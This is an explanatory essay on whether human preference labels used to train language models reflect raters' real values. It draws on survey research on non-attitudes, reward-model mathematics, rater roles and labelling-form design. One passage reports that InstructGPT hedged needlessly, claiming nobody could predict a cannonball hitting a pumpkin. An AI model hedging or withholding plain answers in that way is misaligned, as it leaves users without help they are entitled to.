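# Can human feedback give AI its raters' values when their preferences are unstable or absent?

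## What human feedback is assumed to measure

In March 1947 the American magazine *Tide* published a survey in which Sam Gill, a marketing researcher, had asked people for their opinion of the Metallic Metals Act, a law he had made up. Respondents could call it a good move for the United States, a matter for the individual states, all right for foreign countries but unnecessary at home, or of no value at all. Seventy per cent claimed an opinion. According to Gizmodo, more than half of the respondents said the states should decide, and only about 4 per cent chose "of no value at all".

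The survey became a standard warning about multiple-choice questions, but it is weak evidence. Gill reported neither the size nor the make-up of his sample. The survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser later looked for documentation, found none, and treated the story as an anecdote. Better surveys found smaller percentages. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981), a review of research on survey answers that don't reflect real opinions, reports that 26 to 31% of a national sample offered opinions on two extremely obscure pieces of legislation, and that 33% of a Cincinnati-area sample took sides on an invented one.

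Their answers need not be random. Some people, seemingly few, confuse the law with a real one, and some pick blindly to avoid saying "don't know". Many others guess what the law does from its name. One of Schuman and Presser's obscure bills, the Monetary Control Act, dealt with bank regulation. As Smith reconstructs the reasoning, respondents favoured curbing inflation and supported the act because they took it for an anti-inflation programme. Their answers expressed a real view about inflation rather than about the act.

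AI companies use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on people's judgements of which answer is better. Developers treat each judgement as a sign of what the person values, and hope the trained model will act on those values. If some of these people had no view until they were asked, the model has learned from something other than their values.

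### From a comparison to a trained model

Developers start with a base model, a language model that has learned to continue text and has had no training on human feedback. They usually train it on some example answers first so that it responds to questions. They then give the model a prompt, collect two answers, and show both to a rater, a person they pay or invite to judge AI outputs. The rater picks the answer she finds better, and her recorded choice is called a label. Some projects instead ask for a score on a single answer, or for a graded judgement of how much better one answer is. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF that almost everyone trains on comparisons reduced to "chosen" and "rejected", and keeps the scores separately. Comparisons are appealing because judging is much easier than writing. For example, a person who could not write a good poem about a goldfish can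 still say which of two she likes.

Training involves far more answers than people could read, so the developer next trains a second model, the reward model, to predict what raters would choose. It takes a prompt and an answer and gives out a single number, the score r. The usual link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

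P(rater chooses A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

The predicted probability of choosing answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, called the reward gap. The log-odds of choosing A equal this gap, r(A) − r(B). If A scores 2.1 and B scores 1.0, the gap is 1.1. Since e^1.1 is about 3, the odds are about three to one, and the predicted chance that A wins is about 75%. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of 2.2 gives about 90%.

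The developer fits the reward model by adjusting it so that the formula gives high probability to the choices the raters made. Each label changes the gap between the scores, and less expected labels change it more. At a gap of 1.1, a choice of B narrows the gap three times as much as a choice of A widens it, so the gap settles there when three times as many raters choose A as choose B. The calculation uses only the rater's choice, not her reason for it or whether she had one.

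In the last stage, the language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers commonly add a penalty to keep the language model from changing too much from its starting point. Raters need not take part, because the reward model scores the answers in their place, on prompts that none of them saw. Any patterns it learned from their labels, including accidental ones, therefore apply to all of these answers.

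### What the chain takes for granted

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, identify three assumptions a developer makes by proceeding this way: each rater has a preference about the answers, the rating task captures that preference, and combining the labels recovers the true signal where raters disagree. A growing body of work on "pluralistic alignment" already disputes the third assumption, holding that disagreement often reflects real differences in values, which an average wipes out. Ghafouri and colleagues challenge the first two. They argue that developers should ask whether the labels reflect preferences at all before asking how to combine those preferences.

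The first assumption carries so much weight for a theoretical reason. In 1947, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out a theorem showing that if a person's preferences obey a few axioms, a single numerical scale can represent them. One axiom, completeness, requires that the person can compare any two options, so that she prefers one or finds them equally good. Lambert says RLHF relies on this theorem to justify fitting a single score, and thinks that essentially none of its conditions hold for raters, whose preferences drift during labelling and depend on how the developer frames the question. A rater who has no view of a pair fails the completeness condition, because having no basis for comparing two answers is different from finding them equally good. If the form requires a choice, it will still record one.

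How much this matters depends on the item being rated. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that the assumptions are reasonable when raters share an understanding of what they are judging, already have lasting views about it, and use an interface that does not distort those views. Many ordinary comparisons plausibly meet these conditions. If only one answer solves an equation correctly or follows the instructions, competent raters will mostly agree on which is better and would make the same choice a month later.

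The doubtful items are of two kinds. Some require difficult judgments, such as whether an answer is politically neutral, how harmful a request is, or whether a reply to a grieving person has the right tone. A rater may never have thought about the matter, or may see several defensible ways to weigh it. Other items, such as routine greetings, give the rater almost nothing to prefer, but the rater still has to give a score.

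The analogy with opinion polls has limits. Gill's respondents had only a name to go on, whereas a rater can read both answers, and Ghafouri and colleagues grant that comparing them is sometimes a more direct task than answering a question about abstract preferences. People can also have preferences where there is no right answer, as they do about poetry. But Lambert describes preferences as what developers use when no right answer exists, so the method tends to be used on some of the questions where its first assumption is least secure.

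### Four things a label can be

A held preference is one that the rater has before anyone asks and would express again under an equivalent question. In an example from Lambert's lecture, one answer gives the capital of France as "Paris" and the other adds that it has been the capital since 987 and is home to the Eiffel Tower. A rater holds a preference for brevity if she dislikes padding and would pick the bare answer today, next month, and under a differently worded instruction. Researchers also expect a held preference to predict what the rater actually chooses elsewhere and to fit her related views. Her expression of it may still vary. One rater scored an AI's agreement with the statement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person at 63 on one occasion and 85 on another. Ghafouri and colleagues read this as a real attitude that had not yet settled.

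That example and the next three come from PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers. Raters scored answers on a 100-point scale, and some happened to score the same answer more than once.

A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no view on the question. The term comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that many Americans' answers to the same policy question shifted almost at random from one interview to the next. In PRISM, one rater scored the same chatbot reply to "Hello" ("Hi there! How can I help you today?") 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, which suggests that the scores didn't reflect any real view about greetings.

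Ignorance of a subject is different from a non-attitude. Smith gives the example of a free-market conservative who has a genuine position against raising the minimum wage without knowing its current level. A rater with no medical training may likewise have a firm, stable preference for answers that tell people to see a doctor.

A rater with a constructed preference forms a view while answering, based on whatever the question makes salient. The same person rated a chatbot's neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" at 87 and at 54. Such a reply may seem balanced to someone thinking about fairness and evasive to someone who wants an answer. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the two scores reflect which reading the rater had in mind at the time. Psychologists have documented the general pattern at length, most strikingly in people who choose one option over another and then put a higher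 number on the option they turned down. A developer can learn from such a label what the rater cares about once a consideration comes to mind, but not which consideration will come to mind next time.

The remaining possibility is that an answer is a measurement artifact, caused by a fault in the task or by careless reading. One chatbot repeated the user's prompt word for word. A rater scored this reply 1, which seems right, but on another occasion scored it 47, which suggests that she had not read it.

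The researchers inferred these classifications from scores in an existing dataset, and some could be wrong. A person may score a greeting by comparing it with the replies she has just seen, so 10 and 100 might both make sense. The categories also overlap. Smith complains that it was never clear "just how vacuous a response has to be" to count as a non-attitude. Converse's descriptions seem to cover people who have no idea what the question means, people who understand it but do not care, and people who sincerely make up their minds on the spot. The last group would count here as having constructed preferences. Smith concludes that attitudes and non-attitudes lie on a continuum, and Ghafouri and colleagues say much the same of their four categories, which they rank by how much a label reveals about the rater's values.

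His Monetary Control Act respondents show why this blurred distinction matters in practice. A rater comparing two answers about a drug policy she has never heard of might pick the one that sounds more cautious. Her choice would give almost no information as a label about drug policy, but it may be quite reliable as a label about caution. The reward model is trained on that choice with no indication of which of the two it reflects.

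### A missing preference and a real disagreement

Suppose 100 raters compare two answers, A and B, to a question about immigration, and they split evenly. Perhaps 50 firmly prefer A and 50 firmly prefer B, or perhaps none has a view and all 100 pick on a whim. The Bradley–Terry formula gives a reward gap of zero in both cases.

An uneven split can be even more misleading. Suppose 50 raters firmly prefer A and another 50 guess. Half of the guessers would be expected to choose A and half B, so we would expect 75 votes for A and 25 for B, the same count as if a quarter of the raters preferred B. A developer who wanted to respect that apparent minority might train a version of the model for people who prefer B, even though none of the raters do.

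Opposed preferences and missing preferences therefore need different remedies. When people hold opposed preferences, their values conflict, and it makes sense to argue about whether to average them, represent them separately, or let each user have a model to her taste. None of these methods can work where the preference is missing. Some apparent disagreement is about what the question means. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both may hold stable preferences, apply them faithfully, and differ only in how they read the word. It would be a mistake to respond with personalised models when the question could be made clearer.

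A single rater may choose A in 75% of the situations in which she meets the pair. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this can count as a weak preference, and that training on it is defensible when her choices vary because legitimate considerations matter more in some contexts than in others. They object to grouping her with people who have no preference, or whose choices depend on the wording or order of the answers.

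### Where people still come in

Much AI training in 2026 needs no human rater. When a maths problem has a known answer or code must pass a test, a program can assign the reward. Language models also grade other models' answers, sometimes against written principles. One could reasonably ask whether human labels still matter much.

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, Anthropic says it engages workers through data platforms to improve its models by "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". It also says its later training aims to produce an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in the company's own constitution for Claude. The workers' choices therefore contribute to a process whose target Anthropic at least partly wrote down in advance.

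Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a disclosure for the European Union, lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning" for both text and images, but doesn't specify whether the preferences came from people or models. It does state that chats may be used in training when users give feedback through the thumbs buttons. Unlike paid raters, these users don't have to give feedback, so non-attitudes may be less common among those who do.

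OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists human-generated text, user interactions, synthetic data, and material from vendors and experienced professionals, but does not mention preference labels. Elsewhere, OpenAI credits improvements in Astra's alignment partly to "our grading during reinforcement learning", which could mean human graders, automated ones, or both. This is too little evidence to conclude that OpenAI has stopped using human preferences or that it relies on them heavily. Neither company's training summary gives a share for human labels.

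Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such labels may become less important, but maintain that they remain central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation. Demand is clear in evaluation, at least. Lambert notes that Arena, best known for a public leaderboard on which people compare chatbots' answers, reached annualised revenue of about $100 million in 2026, within roughly eight months of launching a paid testing service for businesses.

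As checkable rewards spread, a developer could collect far fewer human labels, yet a larger fraction of them may come from people who had no settled view to report. Programs take over the items that have one demonstrably right answer, which are also the items on which raters' preferences were most dependable. The items left for human judgement are more often about tone, harm and political balance.

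## Deciding whose judgement the labels should represent

A developer can't tell how much missing preferences matter until it has decided what the labels are for. A rater with no opinion on immigration can still judge answers about it well if her job is to check them against a policy someone else wrote, but her label is almost useless if her job is to represent the public's views.

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026, FAccT) distinguishes three roles that raters can play and complains that developers rarely say which one they intend.

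### Three roles for a rater

In the role that Coyne calls extension, raters stand in for the model's designers, who have views about how it should behave but no time to judge every answer. The rater tries to judge each answer as the designers would, so they can overrule any label they disagree with.

Raters in the evidence role tell designers something the designers don't already know. This may be a fact, such as whether an answer gives the right dose of a medicine, or what a community thinks, such as whether its members would find a joke offensive. Designers who discard one of these labels because they dislike it lose information.

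In the authority role, a rater's answer counts because of who she is rather than what she knows. Coyne compares such raters to a "mini-legislature", a random or representative group whose decisions give the developer a reason to change the model even when the developer thinks they are wrong. He accepts that a single rater doesn't have this authority. The developer must also agree to defer to the group, which it seldom does explicitly.

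Each role calls for a different way of collecting labels:

| Role | Choose raters who | Ask, for example | Check the labels by | Combine them into |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | judge as the designers do | which answer best fits company policy | agreement with the designers' own labels, or among raters | usually one verdict |
| Evidence about facts | know the subject | whether the answer is true, given what the rater knows | agreement among raters | usually one verdict |
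| Evidence about a community's preferences | represent the community, or know it well | whether most people would find the answer offensive | something other than agreement | the share on each side |
| Authority | form a random, representative sample | whether the system should be able to give this answer | something other than agreement | whatever a fair voting rule gives |

Agreement among raters is a sensible check when there is one right answer. But a sample of a divided public should disagree, so a developer who drops the outliers excludes part of that public. Similarly, when labels are combined, an even split on a question of fact suggests that the raters don't know the answer, but an even split on what a community finds offensive may be what the developer wanted to learn. On the question of authority, Coyne treats majority rule as the usual starting point, and thinks it is easier to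 defend when people vote on many issues, because those who lose one vote may win another.

In an earlier, simpler framework, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023, *The Empty Signifier Problem*) separate prescriptive projects, which give raters detailed definitions so that the data encode a single belief, from descriptive ones, which leave the terms open to record many beliefs. They ask developers to state whether they are studying disagreement between raters or trying to remove it as noise. Prescriptive labelling largely matches extension, but a descriptive project could be either polling its raters or letting them decide, and only Coyne's scheme separates the two.

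### What a missing preference does in each role

Coyne does not discuss raters who have no view, so the consequences below are inferences from his account.

A rater whose labels should represent the designers' judgement needs to know their policy. She doesn't need an opinion of her own, and lacking one may even help, because it could conflict with the policy. But when the policy doesn't cover a case, she has to guess what the designers would say, and they may never have thought about it. If they haven't, the missing preference is theirs, and they can supply it by deciding the case and adding their decision to the instructions.

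A rater who reports facts needs to be competent. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet showed why many moderately competent judges can do well together. If 11 people independently judge a yes-or-no question and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 75% of the time. With 101 people, it is right about 98% of the time. But if everyone is guessing, the majority is right half the time, however many people the developer hires. The majority could do worse if the guessers share a mistaken habit, such as trusting whichever answer sounds more confident, because their errors then don't cancel out.

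When the labels should represent a community's preferences, a rater can serve as an informant or as one member of a sample. An informant reports on other people, for example by saying what most people around her would find offensive. She needs to know those people, but her own view doesn't matter. A rater who is part of a sample needs a preference of her own to contribute. Suppose 30 people out of 100 prefer answer A, 10 prefer answer B and 60 have no view. If the form forces a choice and the 60 split evenly, the votes will be 60 for A and 40 for B. The developer would then conclude that the community is divided, and would lose the information that most people have no view and that those who do favour A by three to one.

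Raters who exercise authority on the public's behalf need views most of all. If most of the sample has no view, the outcome may depend largely on how the developer worded the question or which answer it put first, and the developer would then be deferring to its own drafting. This problem remains even if authority comes from who the raters are. In that case, a careless label should perhaps bind the developer, just as election results bind everyone even though some people vote on a whim. It is less of a problem if raters form a view during the process. Jurors normally begin a trial with no opinion about what happened, and other people accept their verdict partly because the jurors heard the evidence before reaching it.

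### Two projects from 2022

Two early projects published unusually full accounts of how they chose raters, but neither account is a reliable guide to what the same companies do in 2026.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, one of the first general-purpose language models to use RLHF. The researchers hired about 40 contractors as raters. Applicants ranked answers and flagged sensitive text, and the researchers selected those whose judgements matched their own, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement on each task. The researchers also wrote the instructions and answered raters' questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. They acknowledge that, as a result, "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and by proxy to OpenAI's. Coyne classes the project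 as extension.

Ouyang and colleagues told raters to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and they suspect this is partly why InstructGPT hedged on simple questions. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. The reward model could have learned to favour hedging from the raters' labels even if the raters had no particular taste for it.

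Few of InstructGPT's prompts were the kind on which people obviously lack views. Raters tagged about 7% of the reward model's training prompts as having sensitive content, and about 1% as asking for a moral judgement. Even so, the raters agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. A second group, from the same suppliers but without the screening test, agreed about 77% of the time, so the screening doesn't seem to explain the agreement. If the goal is extension, the remaining disagreement is error that better instructions might reduce. The researchers had little chance to spot it in individual comparisons, because to save money they usually had only one person label each.

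Anthropic took nearly the opposite approach. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) say they mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit". They picked their regular raters for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and did not screen them for agreement. They hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would do as well as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. In Coyne's reading, these raters had the evidence role and were chosen as thoughtful judges of a difficult question.

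When Bai and colleagues later labelled about 320 comparisons themselves, they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. This would be a poor result if the raters' job had been to extend the researchers' judgement, but it is ambiguous if their labels were meant as evidence of their own views. The raters might have held considered views that differed from the researchers', or they might often have had no view. Some of the disagreement may have been random, because the largest reward model, trained on the crowdworkers' labels, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. That would be expected if training had averaged out some of the crowdworkers' noise. However, the difference was small, and the researchers suspected that the sample was a poor one.

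The raters could signal indifference. The form recorded how strongly they preferred an answer, and the instructions told them to click near the middle if two answers were equally good or bad. The researchers left out any comparison with the weakest level of preference. This would remove comparisons where a rater noticed that she had no preference, but not those where she made up a reason on the spot and clicked with confidence.

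The raters' freedom also had limits. They had detailed instructions that the assistant should always be polite and friendly, and that they should never reward invented facts. Staff discussed difficult cases with regular raters on Slack. Coyne objects that this diluted the independent judgement Anthropic had chosen them for, though he allows that it may have been necessary in practice.

Anthropic soon changed its approach. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), a language model, rather than people, judged harmlessness by applying written principles that Anthropic's researchers had chosen. The researchers trained their initial models on people's helpfulness labels alone, and used human harmlessness labels only to train other models for comparison. Coyne points out that choosing the principles is itself a way of extending the designers' preferences, even when no rater is involved.

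### How unclear instructions mix the roles

For InstructGPT's final evaluations, OpenAI told raters to ensure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". It also explained how to trade these off, and raters had to apply that ranking even if they disagreed with it. Whether an answer is truthful, however, is a matter of fact. For borderline cases, OpenAI asked raters which answer they would rather receive from an assistant trying to help them, which sounds like a request for their own preferences.

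Coyne calls the likely result fragmentation. Each rater chooses a role on her own, perhaps without noticing, and the developer gets labels that mix company policy, factual judgement and personal taste. He suggests that this partly explains why raters so often disagree. Switching roles could also make a rater with stable preferences look unstable. If she applies company policy on Monday and her own view on Tuesday, her labels may conflict even though neither the policy nor her view has changed.

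Mixing roles is not always a mistake. A jury has authority because of how the court selected it, and its verdict is also evidence of what happened. If the designers themselves want the model to follow community standards, they should choose raters who know those standards. Coyne thinks extension and authority can't be combined, because raters are not independent of a developer that selected and corrected them to agree with it. Similarly, a developer that wants to learn what a community thinks undermines its own purpose if it removes raters who disagree with its staff, which Coyne calls self-defeat.

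His most serious charge is that a developer misattributes the labels, presenting them as the judgement of experts or the public while keeping control of the result. If the model then does harm, the raters appear partly responsible. Kirk and colleagues had a similar worry that projects which leave their terms undefined can look like grassroots exercises, when often a few US-based crowdworkers supply the definitions for everyone. Of the 28 regular raters who replied to a survey by Anthropic, 19 described themselves as white and none was 55 or older.

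Neither 2022 paper hides this. Ouyang and colleagues say they are not claiming that researchers, hired raters or customers are the right source of preferences. Bai and colleagues say they avoided the question of how deployed AI systems ought to behave, and that researchers alone should not answer it. They suggest that an independent organisation could build a preference dataset with wider participation. The criticism of hiding whose judgement the labels represent applies better to anyone who trains a model on data like theirs and calls it aligned with "human values".

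Developers can more easily misattribute the judgement behind labels by accident when raters lack preferences. If most people in a representative sample had no view, the wording, examples and layout, all chosen by the developer, may have determined many of the answers. The developer might still sincerely report that the public had decided, having left every label untouched.

### Whether preferences are the right target

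Some critics think that even stable, sincere preferences are the wrong target. Zhi-Xuan and others, in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), argue that a preference leaves out much of what a value contains. Two people may both rank A above B, one because A is kinder and the other because it is more honest, and the ranking doesn't record the difference. Some values may also have no common measure, in which case no single score can represent them. And the standard theory of rational choice requires preferences to be consistent but not acceptable, so a consistently cruel person can satisfy it.

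They propose aligning an AI system with norms that suit its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and having the people it affects negotiate those norms. Many jobs already have similar norms. For example, a librarian who refuses to tell one reader what another has borrowed is doing her job well, even if the first reader strongly wants to know.

On this view, a rater's missing preference matters less because she would apply agreed norms, much as a rater in the extension role applies the designers' policy. But people still have to negotiate those norms, and they may have no settled views about how a chatbot should behave. The proposal therefore moves the problem to an earlier stage, where people at least have time to think and argue, though they may not agree on contested questions.

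There is also a case for keeping preferences as labels. Bai and colleagues expect human feedback to be most useful where people have "complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate". Most people can tell a patronising reply from a kind one, but would struggle to write a rule for doing so. Applying norms takes this kind of judgement too, since a rule requiring respect does not determine whether a particular joke breaks it. Kirk and colleagues add that asking broadly which answer people prefer can reveal problems that nobody thought to put in the guidelines. On matters of taste, it is hard to see what a developer should consult other than people's preferences.

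The critics seem right that a reward score is a poor summary of what someone values. This is a weaker argument against collecting comparisons, because a comparison doesn't have to express a preference. It can record whether an answer follows a norm or gets a fact right, as long as the developer asked about that and chose raters who could judge it.

### Should a chatbot take a side?

Bai and colleagues asked their model, "Should two men be allowed to marry?" It replied that it had no personal opinions, then said that all US states allowed such marriages, concluded "in short, yes", and added that 60% of Americans were in favour. Suppose a developer shows raters this answer next to one that sets out the main arguments and draws no conclusion.

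If the raters are extending the developer's judgement, they look up its policy on contested political questions. If the policy requires neutrality, they choose the second answer, whatever they think about marriage. If there is no policy, they should ask for one.

If raters are giving evidence about facts, they can check the legal claim and the poll figure, and the developer should look for people who know about both. But they can't establish as a fact that the model should have said yes. The model's answer blurs the difference between fact and judgement by moving from what the law permits to what it should permit. It also assumes an American reader, which Bai and colleagues attribute to US-based crowdworkers having trained the model in English.

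To learn about a community's preferences, the developer would first have to choose the community, since a sample of Americans and a sample of the model's users worldwide might well give different results. It would then ask the sample which answer they would rather receive, and record the percentage who prefer each. The developer could still decide what to do about the results. If it grants the sample authority, however, it has to train the model to behave as the sample decides.

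Coyne would choose between these by asking what kind of standard applies. He thinks raters should supply evidence about the facts where facts settle the matter, and about community attitudes where those make something right or wrong, as with offensive language. Where reasonable people keep disagreeing and nothing settles the question, he favours extension for matters such as tone, because a company has a legitimate interest in how its product talks to people, and authority for political controversies. He thinks the public should have a say in whether a model answers even a factual political question, such as who won the 2020 US presidential election.

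Extension has an advantage here too, as Coyne himself recognises, because it leaves the company clearly responsible for what its model does. He also recommends splitting items like this one, so that one set of raters checks the legal claim and another considers whether the model should take a side. He leaves open how much weight each set of labels should get.

Missing preferences also do the most damage when raters are treated as authorities. Here they need a preference about whether a chatbot should express an opinion on marriage. Many people have firm opinions about marriage but may never have considered that question. Such a rater could easily pick the answer that agrees with her about marriage, and the developer would count it as a vote on how chatbots should behave.

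## Choosing the question and the answer format

Suppose a developer has decided to let a sample of the public settle whether its chatbot may take a side on marriage. The developer still has to word the question and lay out the form, and either choice can lead a rater who had no opinion to give an answer.

In an influential 1991 account, the survey researcher Jon Krosnick argued that many people satisfice when they answer survey questions, meaning they settle for an acceptable answer to save effort. To answer carefully, a person has to work out what the question means, recall what bears on it, form a judgement, and match that judgement to one of the options. This is tiring, and she usually gains little by it. She might instead take the first option that seems reasonable, give every item the same score, or pick at random. Krosnick expected more satisficing when the question is hard, when the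 person finds this kind of thinking difficult, and when she has little reason to care. All three conditions may apply to a rater on her two-hundredth comparison of the day.

Satisficing is different from having no view. A satisficer may have a preference but not bother to consult it, while a conscientious rater may look for one and find none. This makes forms hard to design, because a feature that helps the conscientious rater can also let the satisficer avoid the effort of answering carefully.

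### Letting raters decline

Letting people say they have no opinion removes many made-up answers. In the Cincinnati survey about an invented law, the share of people taking sides fell from a third to at most 10% when they had this option, according to *Other problems with polls*, a page from a psychology textbook. In *Opinions on Fictitious Issues*, Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick (1986) experimented with three more invented issues and concluded that people answer largely because they feel pressure to, which comes from how interviewers ask the question and handle "don't know".

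Some of the pressure to give an opinion may come from how respondents see themselves. Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, found that Britons who said they were interested in politics were more likely to give opinions on policies that didn't exist, especially if the interviewer had asked about their interest first. Raters recruited for their enthusiasm might also feel obliged to have a view.

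*The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues, 2002) presents the case against the option, using nine experiments from three household surveys. The least educated respondents and those making little effort were most likely to choose it, and more people chose it late in the survey. If the option had mainly removed people with no opinion, the remaining answers should have been more reliable, but they weren't. The researchers concluded that it discourages some people from doing the work needed to report opinions they really have. Many survey organisations stopped offering it.

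In *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, Elkjær and Wlezien (2024) asked 4,810 Americans online whether they supported or opposed eight policies. Half saw a "don't know" option, and the other half could only skip the question. Those who could only skip did so 10 times in 19,240 answers, or 0.05% of the time. Those who saw "don't know" declined to answer 15% of the time overall and 38.5% of the time on the estate tax. One respondent said she didn't know about the estate tax and was then asked again without that option. She told the researchers to treat her second answer as "forced and therefore invalid".

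The two accounts predict different effects of removing the "don't know" option. If the people who choose it have views much like everyone else's, removing it adds answers without changing the balance of opinion, but if they would otherwise guess, it pulls the result towards 50–50. Across all eight issues the pull was about one percentage point, too small to distinguish from chance. It was larger among the least informed 18% of respondents. On the estate tax, this group split almost evenly when the form had no "don't know" option, but when it had one, only 39% of those who gave an opinion wanted to keep the tax. Infrastructure and abortion showed smaller shifts of the same kind, and three of the eight issues showed none. With so many issues and subgroups to examine, no single result is strong evidence, but together they suggest that each account is right about some people.

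Asking people how sure they are is a weak substitute for offering a "don't know" option. Respondents who had that option were more confident in the answers they gave, which suggests that some of the less certain people had chosen "don't know". But even on the estate tax, 79% of those who answered said they were fairly or extremely sure. A developer who kept only confident labels would probably keep many invented ones.

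Whether a labelling form should have a "no opinion" button depends partly on whose labels the developer is willing to risk losing. If Krosnick and his colleagues are right, the button will lose real preferences, disproportionately from less educated raters, which is a serious fault in a sample meant to represent the public. Leaving it out also biases the results, by making the least informed raters appear more divided than they are. It seems sensible to offer the button on items where many people plausibly lack a view, such as whether an answer is politically neutral, and to omit it where careful reading would settle the matter. The developer could also ask anyone who declines to pick a reason from a short list, so that declining is no longer the fastest way through the task. If raters are supposed to apply company policy, a button labelled "the policy doesn't cover this" would be more useful.

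A skip button is not enough, at least if raters behave like Elkjær and Wlezien's respondents.

### Equally good, or no way to tell

Many labelling forms already have a tie option, but raters may use it both for answers that seem equally good and for answers they can't compare. Developers often discard both kinds of tie. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) dropped every "equal" label before training their reward model, reasoning that a model can't learn from such examples under the usual training objective. More recently, *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) describes a dataset in which a rule, rather than a person, judged 3,600 comparisons. The researchers discarded the ties and kept 1,220 pairs.

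A developer can count each tie as half a vote for each answer instead of discarding it, which pulls the reward gap towards zero. Suppose 40 raters choose A, 20 choose B and 40 choose the tie option. If the developer drops the ties, the odds are two to one and the Bradley–Terry gap is about 0.69. If it splits them, the count becomes 60 to 40 and the gap falls to about 0.41. The smaller gap is the better estimate if those 40 raters found the answers equally good. If they had no view, splitting their votes trains the model to score the answers as close in quality, even though no rater said they were.

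The effect is largest where the answers are hardest to tell apart. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that ties in votes from Chatbot Arena, the public leaderboard, were most common between models of similar strength. The median tie rate among the closest pairs was 21.1%. Dropping ties makes small differences look easier to detect than they are.

The remedy is to give raters separate buttons for "equal" and "depends". *Mind the Gap* (2026) offers both answers to language models choosing between two actions in a moral dilemma. The researchers leave these neutral answers out of the rankings and report them separately. A developer could treat human labels the same way, and would then know which topics its raters found hard to judge.

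Frequent abstention doesn't necessarily mean a lack of bias. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), which tests language models for social bias, reports that a neutral option rarely changed the results by more than five percentage points. When the models didn't choose that option, their answers were about as skewed as they were without it. People may behave differently, but this would be worth checking.

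### Comparing answers or scoring them

In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed that people can prefer one option when they choose between two and the other when they give each a number. They offered students pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Each is worth about $3.95 on average. Many students chose the safer bet but asked for more money to part with the riskier one. Of 173 students, 127 did this with every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet.

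The usual explanation is that people who set a price start from the amount they could win, because both are amounts of money, and don't adjust enough for the odds. Choosing between bets draws more attention to the chance of winning. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding but reproduced it with real payments. Slovic later argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that how people are asked helps determine which preference they construct.

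Bansal and colleagues looked for something similar in judgements of chatbot answers. Thirteen crowdworkers scored single answers from 1 to 7, and another 13 compared the same answers in pairs, with "equal" as an option. Four people labelled each item. The researchers turned the scores into preferences, so that an answer with a 5 beat an answer with a 4. Across 500 pairs, the preferences from the two formats disagreed 59.4% of the time.

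This number is less alarming than it looks. Only 14.2% of the pairs were outright reversals. In another 45%, one format gave a tie and the other a preference, which can easily happen on a seven-point scale when most answers score above 4. Different people also rated in each format, and they would have disagreed somewhat anyway. Bansal and colleagues found 62.7% agreement between one rater's comparisons and the majority of three others, giving half credit when only one side said "equal". Scored the same way, agreement between the two formats is about 63%. The calculations aren't exactly parallel, but they leave little reason to blame the format for most of the disagreement.

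The researchers suggest that raters reward dense, detailed answers when scoring and accuracy when comparing. But this explanation is doubtful, because in an example they discuss, the people comparing preferred the denser answer and the people scoring marked it down. It seems safer to say that the two formats conflict mostly on close calls. When both gave a clear preference, the scores differed by an average of 1.58 points where the formats agreed and 1.28 where they conflicted.

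Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, removed the main weakness by having the same people use both formats. They gave 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's 2022 dataset to 33 computer science students, who scored the answers from 1 to 5 and, at another time and in a different order, compared them. A student's two sets of labels implied the same preference 60% of the time. Counting a tie in either format as compatible with any preference raises this to 88%, so the two formats implied opposite preferences about 12% of the time.

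Two students making the comparisons agreed 59% of the time, about as often as a student agreed with herself after changing format. The format may change what people judge, as Dsouza and Kovatchev suspect, or many of these preferences may have been weak to begin with. Telling which would require knowing how often a student repeats her own answer in the same format, but Dsouza and Kovatchev didn't ask for repeats.

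They also found that the items students strongly disagreed on when scoring were mostly not the ones they strongly disagreed on when comparing. A developer who deletes "ambiguous" items after using one format may therefore delete items that are ambiguous only in that format. Comparisons also did not produce clearly better agreement than scores, though developers commonly prefer comparisons because they expect better agreement.

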